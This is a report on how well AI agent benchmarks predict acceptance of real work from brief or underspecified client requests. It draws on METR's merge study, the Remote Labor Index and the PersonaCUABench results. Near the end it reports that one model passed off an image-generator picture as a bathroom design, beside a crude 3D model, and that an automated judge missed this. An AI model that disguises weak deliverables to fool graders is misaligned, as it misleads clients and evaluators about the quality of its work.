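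Their figures do not support the stronger claim in their summary, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through beat no answer by 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs. The clearest case of harm in the table is for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25% with an answer and 33% without, a difference of about two successes.

In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents chose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider these times too late for questions about goals. But in their forced experiment on TheAgentCompany, goal information made little difference at any time, so it is unclear whether the delay made results worse.

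### Clients who hint, and clients who add requirements

Clients sometimes answer indirectly. In UserBench, Qian and colleagues simulate people planning trips, each with hidden preferences. Someone who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and a wish to minimise transit time. The simulated user reveals a preference when the agent asks about a relevant subject, or after several turns without progress. The agent then chooses among flights, hotels and other options. The best option scores 1, any other option that satisfies every preference scores 0.8, and the rest score 0.

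The models tested are from 2024 and 2025 and are well out of date. When they could submit only one option for each part of the trip, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences (34%), about three-quarters of them through its own questions. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.33. When models could submit several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it uncovered only 15% of the preferences. A model can therefore score well under this rule by covering many possibilities rather than by understanding the client.

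PersonaCUABench tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues took 74 tasks, such as ordering food or sending a job offer, and had a model rewrite each one in the words of four personas. The agent could ask up to five questions. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones.

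Asking questions did little to prevent this. The agents asked 609 questions across 3,330 attempts, and only 24% of those questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the rewritten requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On the 36 tasks that require an action on a website, its success rate with the original instructions fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, a loss of four tasks.

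The reply policy explains the loss of those four tasks. The original instructions were already complete, so the forced question invited the simulated user to add new constraints, but the grader still checked the original instructions. An agent can lower its score by asking a good question and respecting the answer. In a similar case, a user wants to confirm a fixed price before the agent sends an offer. The agent stops without sending it, and the grader marks the task as failed even though the user gives the top satisfaction rating.

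Li and colleagues also find that missing requirements were a minor cause of the overall fall in scores. In 17.1% of the cases that scored lower than with the original instructions, agents lost points only on things the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, they acted on what the user had mentioned and still got at least one requirement wrong. This split is approximate because a model made the judgements, and two human annotators agreed with it only modestly better than chance on whether the user had mentioned a requirement. A vaguely worded requirement could also count as mentioned, and in such cases a question might have helped.

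Real clients may differ from all these simulations. Li and colleagues cite research in which 451 people replaced the simulated users in an earlier benchmark. The simulated users were more polite and talkative than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

### When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking if its expected gain exceeds the cost of interrupting the client:

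p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, r is the chance that the reply corrects it, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the files leave four points open in the board summary. Interrupting the manager takes four minutes of her time, and each question takes her another minute to answer. Assume for now that she can answer all of them, so r = 1.

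| Open point | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious figure for the western region | 5% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Late returns | 30% | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Length | 40% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| File format | 10% | 2 minutes | 0.2 minutes |

A message with a single question takes five minutes, and the suspicious figure and the returns would each justify one. The agent is most confident about the figure, but a mistake there would mislead the board. The question about length isn't worth a separate message, but adding it to one the manager is already reading takes one more minute and saves four. The agent should send her all three questions together, which takes seven minutes and has an expected gain of 46. It should choose a file format itself and mention the choice when it submits the summary.

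The answer also depends on r, the chance of a useful reply. If the manager has no view on late returns, asking about them wastes her time. A separate message about them breaks even when r is 5/12, or about 42%. Simulated users that have the full request can nearly always supply a removed detail when the agent asks for it directly, so r is close to 1 and questions look more valuable than they might be in an office.

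Benchmarks capture parts of this calculation. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but gives a missed question about the file format the same weight as one about the suspicious figure. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask questions and tests them on both complete and incomplete requests, which reveals needless questions. The trained agent asked questions on 85.6% of the incomplete requests and made the right decision in 84.0% of all cases, while other methods with similar asking rates were often less accurate. Pu and colleagues leave a full comparison of the benefits and burdens of asking to future work. They would need to estimate the value of the client's time, which is higher for a chief executive in a meeting than for a supervisor waiting to help.

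## How well do benchmark scores predict results on real work with incomplete instructions?

A manager who uses an agent to write board summaries wants to know how many she can send to the directors without redoing them. Her requests are one line long, but most of the benchmark scores she can look up come from detailed requests. Whether those scores predict how many of her summaries she can send as written is a question of criterion validity.

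### What a proper test would need

Researchers could test how well benchmark scores predict results on real work by giving clients' requests, in their original wording, to several AI systems with known scores. The clients would decide whether to accept each deliverable. Someone who did not know the outcome would rate how complete each request was, for example by noting whether it stated the goal, the context and the constraints. The researchers could then compare benchmark scores with acceptance rates, separately for complete and incomplete requests.

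Researchers would have to assign the requests to systems at random. If managers gave the hardest jobs to the system they trusted most, the best system could end up with the lowest acceptance rate. Managers should also rate how complete each request is before they see the result, because a manager who receives a ten-page summary may only then realise that she never mentioned length.

Such a test would be expensive because estimating one system's acceptance rate on one kind of request to within about 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 requests. Testing ten systems on two kinds of request would take about 7,700. None of the studies discussed here uses this full design, but several use parts of it.

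### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The closest evidence comes from a software study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects that supply 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

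The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI system.

The reviewers would have merged only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, although all of them had originally been accepted. An agent that reproduced those changes exactly would therefore fail this review about a third of the time, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68.

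Based on METR's counts, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems on average, and the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 21%. Dividing by 0.68 raises the second figure to about 31%. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 points and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points.

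The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each change. Some changes were plainly wrong because they did not fix the problem, had bugs, or broke code elsewhere in the project. The other named reason was code quality, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Bug reports rarely include these standards, but a programmer can learn many of them from the surrounding code.

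METR charts the share of each reason for rejection without stating the figures, but its comparisons between models suggest that faulty functionality and poor code quality both mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes did not work properly. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet but gained almost no merges, because many of its additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

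The categories do not separate unstated norms from errors perfectly. Needlessly long code is a fault in any project, and a change can fail to fix the problem because the bug report was ambiguous. The maintainers also disagreed about the human changes, so they may have rejected good work over small points. To check this, METR asked them to rate how close each change was to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human changes scored 80% or more. When METR used 80% as the pass mark, the models' adjusted scores were again about half their test scores, so rejections over small points do not explain the gap.

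The maintainers excused missing tests, which they would normally have required, and this favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. It also assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the benchmark's tests. In a small check, it found a wrongly rejected change in only 1 of 27 problems. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that were too strict, so the real merge rates may be somewhat higher.

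Both verdicts in this study concern the same code, written from the same bug report, so the gap measures the difference between two grading standards. It does not measure how the models would have done with a shorter report. The gap also ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so even a manager of software projects could not correct a benchmark score by subtracting a standard 24 points.

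### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 projects, most of which clients had paid for. The researchers bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. Each project has a written brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects include an advertisement for a tree-care company, a browser game and plans for redesigning an apartment. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

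Evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. They excuse small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. A project passes if it wins a majority of three votes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

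When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project in 240. Neither comparison includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

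The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is due partly to better models and partly to a better harness. The early agents had one hour by default. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time at launch, but two evaluators who each failed 97% of deliverables at random would agree almost as often. Two of the researchers did a more useful check by re-examining a random sample of 50 projects, and they found no acceptable work that the evaluators had failed. The team also audited every deliverable that passed.

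The original clients never saw the agents' work, so the evaluators' verdicts are only estimates of whether the clients would have accepted it. These estimates have a firmer basis than most because the evaluators had the professional's version as an example of what a client had been willing to pay for.

Accounts differ on how complete the briefs are. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* describes them as "underspecified" and contrasts them with GDPval's detailed prompts. Mazeika and colleagues, however, required each brief and its files to contain everything needed for the project. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief, and the researchers went back to freelancers for clarification or missing material. They kept the client's phrasing where they could, but rearranged every brief into sections on the work, the materials and the deliverables. They excluded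 types of work that inherently require talking to the client, and told the agents not to ask questions.

Some briefs are detailed. The apartment brief requires three bathroom designs with at least three views of each, images at least 1,200 pixels long, and six furniture layouts with the main dimensions in feet and inches. Other briefs depend more on the client's taste. One requires two "fun" Halloween advertisements with "playful seasonal visuals", and an agent that has never dealt with the client has to guess what the client finds playful.

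In some projects, the researchers left features of the professional's deliverable out of the brief and told evaluators to ignore them. Some of these features may have come from conversations between freelancer and client, or from the freelancer's own initiative. If so, they are the kind of unstated requirement that a test of short requests should keep.

Most failures at launch had little to do with the client's unstated wishes. In an analysis of about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, with some deliverables in more than one group. One agent produced an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. The "poor quality" group can include work that missed professional standards the brief didn't state, but a more complete brief would not have fixed problems such as empty files.

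### Why the two benchmarks cannot be subtracted

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Brand and Burnham, who compared the benchmarks for Epoch AI, classify both as supplying all the necessary information and nothing more. By that classification, incomplete instructions don't explain the 70-point difference, although Windfall Trust's description could suggest that they do. The benchmarks differ in many other ways.

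| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical deliverable | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio, web games |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | All that the task needs | All that the task needs |
| What counts as success | An expert rates the work as good as or better than the professional's | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's |
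| Average time per grading | Over an hour | About 11 minutes |

The choice of jobs also widened the gap between scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories from the Remote Labor Index because AI systems could already do many of those projects. That kind of work is common in GDPval, where more than half of the tasks are based on research.

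Brand and Burnham attribute the benchmark's low scores to the length of the projects and to models' weakness with images and video. The Center for AI Safety later found evidence against the explanation based on length: an agent's chance of success did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Within this benchmark, the type of work matters more than its duration. Software also limited some agents in the early tests, because they used Linux desktops, which do not run programs such as Photoshop.

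Measuring the effect of specification would require comparing results on the same task with full and incomplete instructions, within one of the benchmarks. For example, researchers could cut the apartment brief to "Please suggest some new layouts for my flat", keep the photographs and floor plan, and ask the same evaluators which results a client would accept. They would also have to decide whether a client who sent that sentence would still expect six layouts.

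### Field evidence from ordinary work

Evidence on ordinary office work is thinner. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. AI systems had improved gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The tasks cover a much broader range of work than METR's study, but they come from a list of what occupations do, not a sample of the messages clients send. AI systems could therefore improve broadly on these tasks while making little progress on one-line requests. If researchers also recorded how complete the instructions were, evaluations on this scale could show whether performance on both was improving together.

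An earlier METR experiment, from early 2025, measured how long developers took to finish tasks. The open-source developers in the study worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's problems by themselves. The two results are compatible because the benchmark measured what a model could do alone, not how much it helped a person. But the slowdown is a reason not to read a score of 50% as half the work done. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold.

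A better test for software could combine two existing methods. Kim and colleagues classified the information in developers' real requests but graded the agents with the benchmark's tests, while METR asked maintainers for their verdicts but did not vary the requests. A new study could classify developers' opening messages to coding agents and record whether the developers kept the code. It should also record any later messages, because a developer who begins with one line may supply the missing details after seeing the first attempt.

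Office work lacks a record as convenient as a merged pull request, which is public and dated. A manager who rewrites half of a board summary before sending it on leaves little trace. Researchers could compare the file the agent delivered with the one the directors received, but they would have to separate corrections from changes of mind. The manager may have decided she wanted a regional table only after seeing a summary without one.

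### How benchmarks define and sample the work

Most benchmark makers do not check their scores against a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues found such a comparison for 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and some evidence of construct validity for 53.4%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The figures also predate most of the professional-task benchmarks discussed here.

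Part of the difficulty is that benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure. About 78% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A definition of "professional work" would be contested too, since the term can mean carrying out a brief or working out what the client needs. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability precisely, state what they have excluded and measure its components separately. A benchmark of board summaries could follow this advice by scoring requests that settle the open points separately from requests that leave them to the agent.

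They also recommend controlling for skills that the benchmark is not meant to test. An agent that cannot produce a valid Word file may still have understood the manager. Benchmark makers could test file production separately, or let the agent try again when the only fault is the format.

Bean and colleagues' advice on sampling is the most relevant to brief requests. About 12% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and only 17% used random sampling for any of their tasks. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A benchmark has a similar bias if it includes only requests that any member of an occupation can complete without help. To represent real work, it would need to sample from the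 requests people actually send, including those that reviewers would have returned for more detail.

Statistical models can help determine whether several benchmarks measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares and combines two existing methods. The first is factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a few underlying abilities from many test results. Applied to language models, it tends to find a single dominant ability that mostly reflects model size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. The second uses scaling laws, which relate performance to size, but it does not account for measurement error and fits the particular benchmarks too closely.

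In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities influence its scores, with some error. He fitted it to a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The fitted model described the data more simply than factor analysis and removed the dominant factor that stood in for size. It also predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than the scaling-law method.

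These are predictions of one set of benchmark scores from another, so they do not establish that benchmark scores predict results on real work. But the finding about size affects how to read any correlation between a benchmark and an outside result. Suppose ten models' scores on fully specified board summaries closely track the share of their summaries that managers accept. If the models range from small and old to large and new, both measures could rise simply because the newer models are better at everything, so the correlation would not show that the benchmark measures skill with one-line requests.

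### How the share of brief requests changes the prediction

Even good measurements of both kinds of task would leave a gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent produces an acceptable board summary 80% of the time from a full request and 40% of the time from a brief one. If 60% of real requests are brief, its expected rate of acceptance is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%

In general,

P = (1 − u)F + uR = F − u(F − R)

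where F is the rate with full requests, R is the rate with brief ones, and u is the share of real requests that are brief. Depending on u, the same agent could have an acceptance rate anywhere between 40% and 80%. Each additional 10 points of brief requests lowers the prediction by 4 points.

No one has measured u for office work in general, and the available figures for other groups of requests vary widely. GDPval's raters called about 8% of its public prompts underspecified. Kim and colleagues found that about 64% of the developers' requests they selected contained only a statement of the problem. Putting these shares into the formula gives 77% and 54%. A manager can't rely on either result, because the first comes from prompts that reviewers had already improved and the second from requests by software developers, whose project code can fill in missing details.

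R is also uncertain. A paired experiment compares jobs of equal difficulty, but people in an office may write one line for routine work and a page for anything awkward. If so, the agent could succeed on more than 40% of the manager's actual one-line requests. It could also succeed on fewer, if clients write least when they have thought least about what they want. Researchers therefore need to measure R on brief requests that people have actually sent, and account for any questions the agent may ask.

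F and R must also measure how often clients accept the work, not how often it passes a rubric. If clients accepted only half of the deliverables that passed, and none that failed, the 56% would fall to 28%. METR's results suggest that this reduction can be large and can differ between projects that use the same benchmark.

### Predicting levels and predicting rankings

The manager needs an estimate of the agent's success rate, such as 56%, to decide whether she can forward its summaries without checking them. To choose between two agents, she only needs to know which will do better, so a benchmark can help with that choice even if its scores are far too high.

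The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an automated judge. It calibrated the judge on earlier models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. Yet the rank correlation between the judge's results and the human ones was 0.90. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model alongside an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator. Noticing the deception required opening the 3D model, and the judge could not reliably operate the software needed to do so.

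Rankings are not always this stable. We can compare the agent from the invented example, A, with another invented agent, B, which succeeds on 70% of full requests and 55% of brief ones.

| Share of brief requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 70% |
| 20% | 72% | 67% |
| 40% | 64% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% | 61% |
| 100% | 40% | 55% |

A benchmark with only full requests would put A ahead by 10 points, but B would be the better choice for anyone whose requests are brief more than 40% of the time. If B succeeded on only 30% of brief requests, the manager could choose A without knowing the share of brief requests. A ranking from full requests is therefore sure to hold for any mix of full and brief requests only when the same agent also leads on brief ones. The reversals in AM-BENCH show that the leader can change, although that benchmark reduced its requests unusually severely.

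Changing the grading standard can also change how models rank. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 reached 39 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 31 when success was judged by the benchmark's tests. GPT-5 fell to 2 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6 when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the reversal is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code quality.

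The 0.90 correlation is also less useful for choosing between current systems than it looks, because much of it reflects the difference between old and new models. The automated judge scored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 less than a point apart, and the human results differed by about five projects in 240, too few to establish which model is better. A manager choosing between two such models could give both of them her last 30 requests, exactly as she wrote them, and count how many of each model's results she would have sent on. A trial this small would reveal only large differences, but it would apply her own standard to her usual mix of brief and detailed requests.
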